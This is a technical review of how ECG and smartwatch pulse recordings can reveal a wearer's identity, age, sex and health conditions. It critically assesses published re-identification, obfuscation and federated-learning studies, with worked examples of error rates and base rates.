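The attack identified 85% of windows correctly, compared with 72% for a simpler neural network and 54% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. At the best threshold, the attack mistook 15.6% of strangers for known people and failed to recognize 12.8% of known people.

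Some of the other results are harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, the share of strangers mistaken for known people fell from 40.5% to 15.6%, as expected. But the share of known people missed also fell, from 35.8% to 12.8%. A stricter threshold on the same scores cannot reject fewer known people, so something else must have changed. Another table in the paper gives error rates of 12% for strangers and 18% for known people. Accuracy was 74% in the scenario the researchers call realistic. The 85% is close to the 86% they got when the attacker had full access to the public data during training.

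The named and nameless windows also came from the same datasets, and often from the same recording. The network could have learned to recognise the equipment or the type of patient in each dataset, which would narrow down the candidates. The study is good evidence that nameless ECGs contain identifying patterns, but it doesn't show that an attacker could match an Apple Watch recording to a hospital ECG with 85% accuracy.

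### How many of the matches would be right

Wang and colleagues report that 97% of the attack's matches were correct in the realistic scenario. That percentage depends on how many strangers are in the test, and in a large public collection, strangers would usually far outnumber the people the attacker knows.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 ECGs, each from a different person, and the attacker has named recordings from 100 of those people. With the error rates at the best threshold, the attack accepts:

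$$100 \times (1 - 0.128) \approx 87 \text{ known people}$$

$$9{,}900 \times 0.156 \approx 1{,}544 \text{ strangers}$$

The share of matches that are right is

$$\frac{87}{87 + 1{,}544} \approx 5\%$$

So about 19 out of 20 matches are wrong. The share could be even higher, since the attack may match some of the 87 known people to the wrong name. With the paper's other pair of error rates, 12% and 18%, the attack accepts 82 known people and 1,188 strangers, so about 6% of the matches are right.

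An attacker who acted on these matches would mostly harm the wrong people, for example by attributing a stranger's heart disease to an employee. But the attack still narrows 10,000 records to 1,631, or about 16 for each person the attacker is looking for, and other information can narrow them further.

Age and sex are the most obvious examples, because public ECG files often include them. Suppose checking sex removes half of the false matches, and checking age removes nine-tenths of the rest. That leaves 77 false matches and all 87 true ones, so 53% of the remaining matches are correct. The hospital, the year of the recording or a known diagnosis could help in the same way.

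The share of correct matches also depends on how many of the people the attacker already knows. If a watch maker has named recordings from 5,000 of the 10,000 people, the same error rates give 4,360 true matches and 780 false ones, so 85% of the matches are correct. This could happen if researchers recruited participants from among the company's customers. And if someone posts online that they joined a particular study, an attacker knows they are in the file.

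Without any of this knowledge, the attacker needs a much lower false acceptance rate. If 100 of the 10,000 people are known, the attack can accept at most 87 of the 9,900 strangers, or 0.9%, for half of its matches to be right. A second named recording from another day might help. More windows from the same recording would help less, because they tend to repeat the same errors.

### Pulse signals from smartwatches

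Tang and colleagues tested whether a watch could use the wearer's pulse to unlock itself. They analysed data from 28 people who wore PPG sensors on both wrists while sitting, standing, walking, jumping and doing other everyday activities. The system classified pairs of six-second windows of the signal as coming from the same person or from different people. None of the people in the test had contributed training data. In a second study, 32 people wore the sensor while sitting on each of five consecutive days.

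| Test | AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting or standing still | 0.98 | 6% |
| Still and moving | 0.82 | 26% |
| Still and moving, after a strict quality filter | 0.99 | 3.5% |
| Seated, one day after enrolment | 0.82 | 26% |
| Seated, three days after enrolment | 0.73 | 33% |

Movement hid much of the identifying information. At a threshold that rejected 10% of genuine pairs, the system accepted 3% of false pairs when people were still and 55% when the data included movement. The best result, an equal error rate of 3.5%, came from discarding about three-quarters of the pairs. Discarding that many may be acceptable to someone who has days of recordings and can wait for a few clean windows, so movement offers little protection against a company that collects PPG around the clock.

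The results got much worse after one day, even though people were seated. For a gap of two days, the paper gives an AUC of 0.81 and an equal error rate of 5.3%. These can't both be right, because an equal error rate of 5.3% implies an AUC of at least 0.90. The AUC fits the results for the other days better.

These error rates are for one pair at a time. An attacker who compares a stranger's pulse with those of 100 named people has 100 chances to make a false match. If the false acceptance rate is 1% per pair and errors are independent, the stranger would falsely match at least one person 63% of the time. At 6%, this would happen almost every time. A system accurate enough to unlock a watch may therefore be of little use for searching a large database.

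Shao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me by My Pulse*, got better results with a research watch that measures PPG in four channels (two green, one red and one infrared). Their network recognised 26 people from four-second windows with 88% accuracy and an equal error rate of 2.8%. With one green channel, accuracy fell to about 44%. The different colours reach different depths in the skin, so releasing a single channel may reveal less about identity. Training only on data from people at rest also lowered accuracy, to about 42%.

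The reported false acceptance rate of 0.48% mostly reflects the number of people in the test. The network was wrong on 11.9% of windows, and each wrong answer counts as a false acceptance for one of the 25 other people, so the rate is 11.9% divided by 25. It describes confusion among enrolled users and doesn't measure how often the network would accept a stranger. The windows also overlapped by half, so neighbouring windows in the training and test data may have shared two seconds of signal.

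In a separate test of strangers by Shao and colleagues, each of 20 users wore the watch and then handed it to two people who weren't in the training data. After a warm-up of about two minutes, the system rejected every stranger. But with only 40 handovers, the actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 7%. In a longer test with one person, the researchers trained the network on ten days of short sessions and then tested it on 18 hours of ordinary life, including driving and a gym workout. It was right 81% of the time.

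The researchers also found that a network trained on one watch worked poorly on data from another watch of the same model, perhaps because of small differences in the sensors and their contact with the skin. An outsider with a recording from a different device would therefore find it harder to identify the wearer than the maker would, since the maker may have months of data from the same watch. Lowering the sampling rate gave little protection. On a public dataset of 22 people, accuracy stayed at 97% to 98% when the researchers reduced the rate from 500 Hz to 25 Hz, and fell by about five percentage points at 20 Hz.

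### Matching a fragment by stretching time

An attacker doesn't always need to train a model. Lange, Schreieder and colleagues (2025), in *Slice it up*, used dynamic time warping, a method that stretches or compresses one signal to line it up with another and then adds up the remaining differences. For signals $A$ and $B$, it tries different ways of pairing up their measurements and keeps the pairing $P$ with the smallest total:

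$$\text{distance}(A,B) = \min_{P} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \delta(a_i, b_j)$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between two paired measurements. The signals 1, 3, 1 and 1, 1, 3, 1 have a distance of zero, because the first 1 in the shorter signal can line up with both 1s at the start of the longer one.

The researchers used WESAD, a dataset of 15 people who wore a wristband while they rested, watched funny videos and did a stressful task. The wristband recorded PPG, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. The attacker took a fragment of a known person's data, compared it with slices of every unnamed recording, and chose the recording with the closest slice as the match. With 16-second fragments, this attack identified all 15 people.

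The test was unusually easy because Lange and colleagues cut each fragment from the recording they then tried to find, and discarded only about 16 seconds on either side of it. They also reduced the signals to one value every 16 seconds, far too few to show individual heartbeats, so the attack wasn't recognising the shape of anyone's pulse. When they added a threshold to deal with strangers, the best setting for WESAD was a distance of zero, meaning that a fragment and its match were identical at the precision they used. Separate stretches of a real recording should rarely be identical, so the way the researchers prepared the data may partly explain the perfect score.

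They also report perfect identification among 10,000 synthetic people, using signal fragments about nine minutes long. A generative model trained on the original 15 people produced the synthetic data, which therefore can't show how much 10,000 real people differ.

The attack is still a plausible threat. If someone shares part of a workout recording through a fitness app, and the full recording also appears in a dataset without names, an attacker could match the two. The comparison with 10,000 recordings took about two minutes on one processor core. A data holder can reduce this risk by checking whether pieces of a recording have already appeared elsewhere under the owner's name.

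### Removing identity from the waveform

If the signal identifies its owner, the builder might try to change it before sharing it, most simply by adding random noise. When Lange and colleagues added enough noise to cut their attack's success from 100% to 25%, the score for detecting stress fell from 0.88 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. An attacker who knew which sensors to use still succeeded 42% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that a noisy version of the public ECG data still allowed 72% accuracy.

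Ki and colleagues tried to change only the parts of an ECG that reveal identity. Their system, REAN, is a neural network that adds a small correction to each eight-second window. The correction can't move any measurement by more than 8% of the range to which they scale each window. They trained REAN with several fixed classifiers, one of which diagnoses heart rhythms while the others recognise identity, sex and age. REAN minimises

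$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} - L_{\text{privacy}} + D$$

The first term grows when the diagnosis becomes less accurate. The second grows when the privacy classifiers make mistakes, and it is subtracted, so training encourages those mistakes. $D$ measures how much the waveform has changed. In practice, each term has a weight.

Altering a signal to hide its owner's identity can work if the changes have little effect on the diagnosis. Ki and colleagues found that the directions in which a small change most affects identity and diagnosis are almost at right angles. They acknowledge that this alone proves little, because two random directions are nearly at right angles when a signal has 2,000 measurements. The stronger evidence is that REAN's changes preserved the diagnosis, while random noise didn't.

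They compared REAN with seven other methods on 500 windows from a collection of 186 people:

| Method | Windows still identified | AUC for heart rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 96.4% | 0.998 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.8% | 0.616 |
| Laplace noise | 3.2% | 0.465 |
| Noise on the most identifying segments | 25.0% | 0.819 |
| REACT, which adjusts noise for each recording | 21.0% | 0.903 |
| PP-VAE, which rebuilds the ECG from a compressed version | 0.4% | 0.639 |
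| PrivECG, which generates an altered ECG | 96.6% | 0.998 |
| Noise on identity-related features | 88.2% | 0.998 |
| REAN | 0.0% | 0.999 |

Most of the other methods either ruined the diagnosis or left people identifiable. Plain accuracy would have hidden some of the damage to diagnosis, because with Gaussian noise it was still 77%, about the same as for always answering "normal".

REAN's diagnostic accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 97.4%, and the slight rise in AUC was within the margin of error. But Ki and colleagues measured this with the same classifier that had guided REAN's training, which distinguishes only four types of rhythm. They didn't test whether a cardiologist could still measure the intervals in the altered ECG or recognise other heart conditions. Anyone sharing ECGs for general research would need those tests too.

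REAN protects privacy less than the table suggests. It had learned to mislead particular classifiers, but it left much of the identifying information in the ECGs. Ki and colleagues showed this by retraining the attacker's classifier on altered ECGs. The classifier identified the owner of 59% of windows when altered ECGs made up 20% of its training data, and 89% when they made up all of it.

To do this, an attacker needs altered ECGs labelled with names. Ki and colleagues treat the 89% as a worst case because it requires a fully labelled set. But REAN always alters the same input in the same way, so anyone with a copy of it can produce that set by running their own named ECGs through it. If the builder installs the software on every user's phone, attackers will probably be able to get a copy. Ki and colleagues conclude that formally limiting the leakage would require randomness, for example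 through differential privacy, and describe REAN as practical obfuscation rather than irreversible anonymisation.

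## Testing whether the signal reveals age, sex or illness

A recording can reveal a person's age, sex or illness even if nobody can tell whose it is. Working out these undisclosed facts is called attribute inference. An attacker needs recordings from other people whose sex or health they know, but not a named recording of the person. A company that has the person's name can add the inferred fact to their file.

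### The frozen-encoder test

The usual test starts with an existing encoder. The tester "freezes" it, meaning that its weights stay as they are, and trains only a small classifier on its embeddings. If the classifier works, the information must already have been in the embeddings. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, describe the test as an attack. For sex, it works like this:

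1. Collect recordings from people whose sex is known.
2. Run the recordings through the frozen encoder.
3. Train a small classifier to predict sex from the embeddings.
4. Apply the classifier to people who contributed no training data.
5. Compare its score with the score from guessing.

The small classifier is often a logistic regression, which gives each number in the embedding $z$ a weight and turns the total into a probability:

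$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w \cdot z)}}$$

Suppose the weights $w$ are 1.5 and −0.5, the constant $b$ is −1, and someone's embedding is (2, 1). The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the classifier gives an 82% probability that the person is female.

The fourth step matters because a classifier trained on other windows from the same person may simply recognise that person. A poor score from only one classifier also proves little. Khan and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier and reported the best result.

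Their baseline for sex is less convincing. They tested encoders for eye movements, voice, typing and gait, and compared every result for sex with 50%. In one typing dataset, 60 of the 99 people with a recorded sex are male, so always answering "male" would be right about 61% of the time. The best accuracy on that dataset was 69%, about 8 percentage points higher, so the leak is much smaller than it appears when compared with 50%.

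An attacker could use an existing encoder instead of building one. *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (2026) tested three PPG models without retraining them. One of them, AI-PPG Age, was trained on data from 212,231 people in the UK Biobank health study and estimates age from a single averaged pulse wave.

### Where age and sex show up in a heartbeat

*ECG Unveiled* (Wang, Kanduri and colleagues, 2024) used measurements that a cardiologist would recognise, rather than embeddings. These were the height and timing of the P wave, the T wave and the three points of the QRS complex: the R peak and the small dips before it (Q) and after it (S). The paper then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it.

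The most useful measurements for inferring sex included the time from R to S and the difference in height between them. The researchers attribute this to differences in the structure of men's and women's hearts. The most useful for inferring age were the height of the T wave relative to the R peak and the time from P to Q, which reflects how long the impulse takes to pass from the atria to the ventricles. Cardio-FL's half-second windows cut off much of the T wave, which might make age harder to infer, but they keep the part of the beat most useful for inferring sex.

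A PPG contains information about age because arteries stiffen as people get older. Pressure waves travel faster through stiff arteries, so the reflected wave reaches the wrist earlier and changes the shape of the pulse.

### How well the signals predict age and sex

| Study | Signal | People | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | 30 to 120 minutes of ECG | 223 from five datasets, 63% male | right group (of six) 67.1% of the time | 75.5% accuracy |
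| Liu and colleagues | 10 seconds of ECG and PPG | Intensive-care patients, 53% male | R² of 0.61 | 81.3% accuracy, AUC 0.900 |
| Erturk and colleagues | Watch PPG from many days | About 32,000 in the test, 63% male | off by 2.9 years on average | AUC 0.997 |

The *ECG Unveiled* result is early and weak. The test covered a fifth of the participants, about 45 people, so the 75.5% accuracy for sex is compatible with a true value from about 63% to 88%. Always answering "male" would score about 63%. The result for age is hard to interpret because 139 of the 223 people came from one dataset of patients with high blood pressure, aged 55 to 72. A classifier that recognised that dataset's equipment could rule out three of the six age groups without using any effect of age on the heart.

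The second result comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Biosignal Fingerprinting*. They trained an encoder on 3.4 million pairs of ECG and PPG segments from hospital patients, froze it, and tested its embeddings on patients whose data it had not seen. R² compares the model's squared errors with those from guessing the average age for everyone:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

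Here $a_i$ is a patient's age, $\hat{a}_i$ the predicted age and $\bar{a}$ the average age. An R² of 0.61 means that the squared errors add up to 39% of what they would be if we guessed the average age for every patient, so the typical error is about 62% as large. If guessing the average were typically off by 16 years, the model would typically be off by about 10. That is accurate enough to tell most 30-year-olds from most 70-year-olds, but not to work out a birth year.

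Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, estimated age much more accurately with Apple Watches. They used an existing PPG encoder from Apple with a simple linear model, and tested on people whose data had not been used to train the linear model. The age estimates were off by 2.9 years on average. Guessing 40 for everyone would be off by at least nine years for half of the study's participants, since only the other half were between 30 and 49. For sex, the AUC was 0.997, which means the scores for men and women barely overlapped.

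The amount of data probably explains much of the gap between the last two studies. Apple's watches recorded PPG a few times a day, and some people took part for years. *HiPPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that predictions of age group, sex and weight category improved as more smartwatch recordings were combined. Its encoder learned from 4 million recordings paired with descriptions such as "a 36-year-old young woman with a normal weight figure". Someone using the model can profile a person without even the small classifier, by comparing that person's pulse with several descriptions and picking the closest. Because the company that collects the data has many recordings of each person, it is much better placed to infer these attributes than an outsider with one short recording.

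### Illness, pregnancy and medication

Erturk and colleagues also tested health conditions. They used surveys to identify most of them and a blood test that reflects average sugar levels to identify diabetes. Their simple baseline used age, sex, body mass index and summaries of the watch's ordinary readings, such as steps and heart rate.

| Attribute | Test set | Share with the attribute | AUC of simple baseline | AUC from PPG |
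|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | about 23,000 weeks | about 20% | 0.737 | 0.829 |
| Pregnancy | about 180,000 weeks | 1% | 0.804 | 0.873 |
| Heart failure | about 27,000 people | 1% | 0.824 | 0.865 |
| Depression | 26,284 people | 39% | 0.728 | 0.781 |
| Calcium-channel blockers | 15,677 people | 7% | 0.793 | 0.825 |
| Opioid painkillers | 15,809 people | 4% | 0.753 | 0.799 |

The PPG encoder beat the baseline every time, but often only slightly. Someone who knows a person's age, sex, weight and activity can already make a fairly good guess about whether that person has heart failure or takes blood pressure medication. The pulse waveform improves the guess most for diabetes and pregnancy.

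In Liu and colleagues' intensive-care data, ten seconds of ECG and PPG predicted a diagnosis of high blood pressure with an AUC of 0.877. About half of the test segments came from patients with the diagnosis. The result may not hold for healthy people wearing watches, because intensive-care patients are often given strong drugs that act on the heart and blood vessels.

The evidence on laboratory values is weaker still. In *HiMAE*, Lee, Tanade and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on PPG from Samsung watches and tested whether it could predict seven blood measurements, including haemoglobin, potassium and white blood cells, from ten-second segments. Using test sets of 202 to 505 examples, they report preliminary signs of predictions better than chance and describe the work as exploratory.

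Their test was also easier than real use because it compared the highest quarter of values with the lowest and left out the middle half, where the hardest cases are. They labelled the high values abnormal and the low ones normal, although a very low haemoglobin level is a sign of anaemia. At most, the test shows that the pulse differs between people with high and low values, not that a watch could find someone with an abnormal blood test.

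### What a group result says about one person

A clear difference between two groups can still leave an attacker unsure about any individual. For example, the pregnancy result's AUC of 0.873 comes from comparing pairs of weeks, one from a pregnancy and one not, but an attacker sees a single week from one woman and has to decide whether she is pregnant.

Suppose the attacker has 10,000 weeks of data, and 100 of them fall in or just after a pregnancy, the same share as in the study. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 10% finds 63 of the 100 weeks but also flags 990 of the other 9,900, so only 6% of the flags are right. With a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker finds only 24 of the 100 weeks and flags 99 others, so about 20% of the flags are right.

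The flag is a poor basis for confronting anyone, but it may be enough for an advertiser to decide who sees adverts for prams. A woman in the flagged group is 6 to 20 times as likely to be pregnant as one chosen at random.

The AUC for pregnancy rose to 0.921 when Erturk and colleagues added activity, sleep temperature and other watch readings. A company could also improve the guess by looking for several weeks in a row that suggest pregnancy. The study doesn't show how early a pregnancy could be detected, because the researchers counted all nine months before the birth and the month after as positive.

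### Why this leak is hard to remove

An encoder built to unlock a phone doesn't need information about the user's sex, so its developer can try to remove it. A medical model may need such information because age and sex help to predict illness.

In Erturk and colleagues' test set, 1.75% of the youngest third took calcium-channel blockers, which treat high blood pressure, compared with 13.5% of the oldest third. Given these shares, predicting who took the drugs from age group alone would give an AUC of 0.70. The PPG encoder's AUC was 0.825 overall but only 0.66 to 0.73 within the three age groups. Its overall score therefore came partly from detecting age, and an encoder with age information removed would probably lose that part of the score.

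Even a perfect detector that output only "takes a calcium-channel blocker" would also reveal something about a person's age, because the oldest third made up 34% of the test set but 64% of the people taking the drugs.

Some developers also build encoders to capture age, sex or illness. Erturk and colleagues built a second encoder for activity data and compared nine designs by how well each predicted age, because age is linked to many conditions. The design that predicted age best also performed best on 25 of 47 health outcomes, far more than any other design. In *PPG-LM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to match pulse recordings from an emergency department with text from the patients' records, including their age, sex, earlier diagnoses and regular medication.

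Khan and colleagues tested four ways of removing attributes such as sex from embeddings. On one voice encoder, the best method cut the accuracy for sex from 86.1% to 52.1%, while the equal error rate for recognising the speaker barely changed, from 0.90% to 0.97%. On one typing encoder, another method cut the accuracy for sex from 63.5% to 55.4% but raised the equal error rate from 12% to 45%, which made the system almost useless. They conclude that how the encoder arranges the information matters more than how much of it leaks. If sex has its own direction in the embedding, a method can remove it with little effect on recognition, but if it is mixed with identity, removing it also removes information about identity. They didn't test heart signals, so anyone applying these methods to ECG or pulse data would have to measure the effect on diagnosis separately.

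Tests by Liu and colleagues show that their embeddings reveal age, sex and high blood pressure, so anyone who stores or shares them should protect them like health records. Liu and colleagues still call the embeddings "privacy-preserving" because the embeddings can replace the raw waveform. Finding out whether someone can also rebuild the waveform from an embedding takes a separate test.

Even if the recordings stay on the watch, an app could infer an illness there and send only the result. Lee and colleagues' encoder takes up 4.8 MB and processes ten seconds of PPG in about a millisecond on a Samsung watch. In a federated system, the model updates might also reveal age, sex or illness, which would have to be tested separately.

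If the diagnosis needs age, the app could ask users for it and pass it directly to the classifier on the phone. The builder could try to remove age from the embedding, so that any embedding that left the phone would reveal less about it. As with REAN's altered ECGs, the builder should then test the altered embeddings with a newly trained attack classifier.

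## Setting up federated training, and what it protects

Altering a heart signal removes only some of what it reveals about identity, sex and illness. Federated learning instead leaves the signal unaltered and keeps it local. This protects against only some threats, and the training setup affects both privacy and accuracy.

### What keeping recordings local protects

The main benefit of federated training is that nobody builds a central store of recordings. *Learning From Others Without Sacrificing Privacy* (Liu, Goetz and colleagues, 2021) describes what this means for a study with wearables. Someone who breaks into the server finds a model and perhaps some updates, but no ECGs. The researchers can't reuse the recordings for another purpose or release them with poor anonymisation. A participant who leaves can cut off access to past recordings without relying on a promise to delete them. Police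 with a warrant for the server would find no recordings there, though they could demand the phone.

Researchers have to choose federated training when they design the study, because it can't protect recordings they have already collected. Leaving the study also doesn't remove what the model has already learned from a participant's heart recordings.

The recordings remain exposed on the device. Cardio-FL, the Android prototype, also keeps a log of its ECG predictions on the phone and displays it in the app, so anyone who can unlock the phone could read it. The updates still go to the server, and the finished model goes to everyone who uses it. Liu, Goetz and colleagues advise the operator not to view or store individual updates or record when each device took part. This limits what a later intruder can find, but participants have to trust the operator to follow this advice.

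Evaluating the model can undo some of the protection. In *Cross-device federated unsupervised learning for the detection of anomalies*, Kapsecker and Jonas (2025) trained a model on 20 iPhones and iPads, then exported the embeddings, beat labels and error scores from every device to one computer for analysis. The ECGs were public, so this harmed nobody. In a real system, the embeddings could reveal users' age and sex, so it would be safer for each phone to compute its own results and send only totals, such as the number of abnormal beats the model missed.

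### A person, a household or a hospital

Hospitals have diagnoses to train on, and they also gain from one another's data. A review by Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, describes a federation that trained models to detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, from ECGs and heart ultrasound. In external validation, the federated model's AUC was 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for models trained at single hospitals.

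If each person is a client, recordings can stay on the wearer's own devices, but each update then contains information about just one person. This arrangement is also less well tested. Kapsecker and Jonas list 16 earlier studies that used federated learning to detect ECG abnormalities. Seven were aimed at institutions and the rest at various small devices, and none used smartphones.

In *Towards Family-Grouped Hierarchical Federated Learning on Sub-5KB Models*, Wu (2026) proposes adding a household layer between wearers' sensors and the server. Each sensor sends its update to a hub at home, such as a router, which averages the family's updates and forwards one result to the server. In a simulation with 43 wearers in 10 families, the server received 10 updates per round instead of 43. Wu describes this as a 76.7% cut in communication, but the cut applies only to traffic with the server. Every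 sensor still exchanges a model with its hub, so total traffic rises by 23% by Wu's formula.

The household average hides individuals only if several people contribute to it. Wu assumes at least three per family. For someone who lives alone, the average is that person's update. If the hub weights members by how much data they have, and one person has 900 windows while two others have 50 each, 90% of the average comes from the first person. Whoever controls the hub can also see each relative's update, which matters if someone wants privacy from a person they live with.

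### How much each client trains per round

An epoch is one pass over a client's data. Training for more epochs per round usually means fewer rounds, so the server gets fewer updates from each client. Kapsecker and Jonas ran 250 rounds of five epochs each, so their server received 250 updates from every device. Cardio-FL's updates are 22 kilobytes each, or about 440 kilobytes per phone over its 20 rounds, so more rounds would add little data to send.

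With too much local training, the clients' models drift apart, and their average can be worse than a model trained on the pooled data. Suppose two clients with equal amounts of data train a single weight $w$. The first client's loss is $4(w-1)^2$ and the second's is $(w-6)^2$. The sum of the losses is smallest at $w = 2$, where it is 20. But if each client trains until it minimizes its own loss, they return 1 and 6. The average is 3.5, where the sum is 31.25. Further rounds don't help, because the clients return 1 and 6 every time.

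A method called FedProx reduces drift by adding a penalty to each client's loss $L_k$ for moving away from the shared weights $w_t$:

$$L_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2} \, \lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

With $\mu = 8$, the two clients in the example settle at about 2.4, much closer to the best value. A larger $\mu$ brings them closer still but takes more rounds. Wu found no benefit from FedProx on ECGs (95.8% accuracy, compared with 96.0% without it), but reported only one setting, $\mu = 0.01$.

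Wu also used five local epochs, and neither Wu nor Kapsecker and Jonas reported results for any other number. So a builder should compare several values, starting with one epoch, on data split by person.

### Which clients take part in each round

A few hospitals can all join every training round, but phones usually take part only while charging, idle and on wi-fi. Liu, Goetz and colleagues warn that this can bias the model towards people whose phones often meet these conditions, and suggest asking participants to make their devices available at set times.

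Even that may not be enough on iPhones. Kapsecker and Jonas found that iOS doesn't let an app choose when a background task runs or for how long. All 20 devices in their experiment took part in every round, but someone had to press a button on each one to start.

Partial participation also limits how much data the server receives from each person. If the server picks 1% of phones at random for each of 250 rounds, a phone sends 2.5 updates on average instead of 250.

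The builder also decides which recordings the model uses. Cardio-FL trains only on ECGs recorded while the wearer is still, because movement distorts the signal. The model therefore learns little about hearts during exercise. It also doesn't classify beats during movement, so it can miss an irregular rhythm that exercise brings on.

### Which parts of the model to share

Cardio-FL keeps its classifier frozen so that unlabelled and possibly noisy data can't directly change how it classifies beats. Freezing the classifier does little for privacy, because Cardio-FL still shares the encoder and decoder, which hold 99% of the weights. It could also reduce accuracy if the encoder changes so much that its embeddings no longer suit a classifier trained on the old ones.

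Clients can also share the encoder while each trains its own classifier. This suits clients that use different labels, and it keeps the classifier's weights, which depend most directly on the diagnoses, on the device. The encoder's updates may still carry information about the diagnoses if the client trains both parts together.

The choice of input can limit a leak more firmly. Vincent, Jarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning*, reduce each 45-second window of ECG to nine numbers that describe the time between beats. Someone who reconstructed the training data from an update would get at most those nine numbers per window, not the shape of the QRS complex. The drawback is that the model can't use that shape either.

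Federated averaging also rules out some models. Vincent and colleagues used logistic regression because its weights form a list of fixed length that the server can average. The server couldn't average random forests this way, because their decision trees differ in structure from client to client.

### Clients whose hearts and labels differ

Normal heartbeats look different from client to client, and some clients have many abnormal beats while others have almost none. Kapsecker and Jonas plotted the embeddings from their federated model and found that they clustered by person, with no clear grouping by type of beat. This makes it hard to set one threshold for everyone. It also suggests that a federated encoder can learn to tell people apart without being trained to.

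The simplest remedy is to train the shared model a little more on each client's own data. Kapsecker and Jonas's model, like Cardio-FL's, has an encoder and a decoder. It flags a beat as abnormal if the decoder rebuilds it poorly or if the beat's embedding is far from that person's average. Ten extra epochs on each device raised the AUC from 0.816 to 0.888. These updates stay on the device, so they leak nothing more to the server.

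That improvement may be smaller on new recordings. The researchers trained on 49 of each person's 50 recording segments, but their published counts add up to all 3.7 million beats, so most of the evaluated beats were also in the training data. Another danger of personal training is that if someone has frequent abnormal beats, the model may learn to rebuild them well and stop flagging them.

A personalised model also tends to work less well for other people. In *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), which used motion data to recognise activities, personalised models scored above 0.8 on their own client's data but only 0.55 to 0.7 on data from all clients, where the shared model scored 0.81. A phone should therefore keep the shared model as well, in case someone else starts using the watch.

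Other remedies change how the server combines updates:

- **Grouping similar clients.** Kapsecker and Jonas cite FedCluster, which gives more weight to updates from similar clients and also distributes a shared set of ECGs with rare conditions. It raised accuracy by up to 52% for clients with very unusual data, but overall accuracy only from 89.09% to 89.26%. If the groups reflect illnesses, a record of who is in which group is itself health data.
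- **Giving every client an equal vote.** Li and colleagues describe a heart-imaging study with four simulated centres in which this raised the AUC from 0.731 to 0.768. It stops the largest centre from dominating, but with phones it would give someone with ten minutes of data as much influence as someone with ten months.
- **Starting from some pooled data.** In a heart-sound study from the same review, sharing 10% of the data raised accuracy from 62.0% to 65.4%. The people whose recordings go into that 10% lose the protection of keeping them local, so a builder should use public or donated data.

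### What federation costs in accuracy

Several of these studies report macro-F1, which is more informative than accuracy when most beats are normal. For each type of beat, precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, and recall is the share of such beats that it finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

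Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all beat types. In MIT-BIH, about 88% of beats are normal, so a model that labels every beat "normal" has about 88% accuracy. Its F1 is 0.94 for normal beats and zero for the other four types, so its macro-F1 is only 0.19.

Four studies compared federated training with training on pooled data:

| Study | Clients | Measure | Pooled | Federated |
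|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Goetz and colleagues | 15 people, simulated | Accuracy | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Kapsecker and Jonas | 20 phones and tablets | AUC | 0.872 | 0.816 |
| Wu | 43 simulated wearers | Macro-F1 | 0.892 | 0.741 |
| Vincent and colleagues, DREAMER data | 5 small computers | Accuracy | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| Same, AMIGOS data | 5 small computers | Accuracy | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| Same, EmoWear data | 5 small computers | Accuracy | 50.9% | 51.0% |

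The loss in performance ranges from almost nothing to a large drop on rare beats. Wu's accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the loss. Grouping the clients into families brought macro-F1 back up to 0.789, but this is little evidence about real families. The standard training half of MIT-BIH has 22 recordings, so the 43 "wearers" can't all be different people, let alone relatives.

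Liu, Goetz and colleagues used the WESAD stress dataset, which includes ECG, breathing, movement and other signals from a chest sensor. Models trained separately for each person reached 90.2%. Federated training scored 2.6 percentage points higher than that, and only 0.4 points lower than training on pooled data.

Vincent and colleagues ran their test on physical devices, using six Raspberry Pis (cheap single-board computers). Five each held data from four or five people in the DREAMER dataset, and the sixth acted as the server. The model used heartbeat data to predict whether someone watching a video clip felt positive or negative. Vincent and colleagues conclude that federated training matches pooled training, but neither model had learned much. Always giving the more common answer would score 51% in DREAMER and, going by the class sizes they list, 58% in EmoWear, where it beats both models.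 The pooled result for AMIGOS is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as 57.76% in one place and 56.76% in another.

#### When more clients seem to make the model worse

*Hybrid Quantum-inspired Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Privacy-Aware Federated Biosignal Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how the number of clients affects classification performance. The researchers divided 70,043 beats from MIT-BIH among 8, 16 or 32 simulated clients and trained for 30 rounds with five local epochs. When every client had the same mix of beat types, the baseline network's macro-F1 fell from 0.726 with 8 clients to 0.672 with 16 and 0.633 with 32. The macro-F1 of the more compact network they propose fell less, from 0.739 to 0.687.

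Part of the drop may come from less training. Going from 8 to 32 clients cuts each client's data from about 8,755 beats to about 2,189, and its training steps per round from roughly 340 to roughly 86, but the number of rounds stays at 30. More rounds might have closed some of the gap.

When the clients had different mixes of beat types, the baseline's score didn't fall at all. It was 0.682 with 8 clients and 0.698 with 32, a difference well within the variation between runs. So with 32 clients, the uneven data gave a better score than the even data. The results for supraventricular beats, which are early beats that start above the ventricles, help to explain this:

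| Baseline network, 32 clients | Supraventricular beats found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix for every client | 74% | 28% |
| Different mixes | 37% | 77% |

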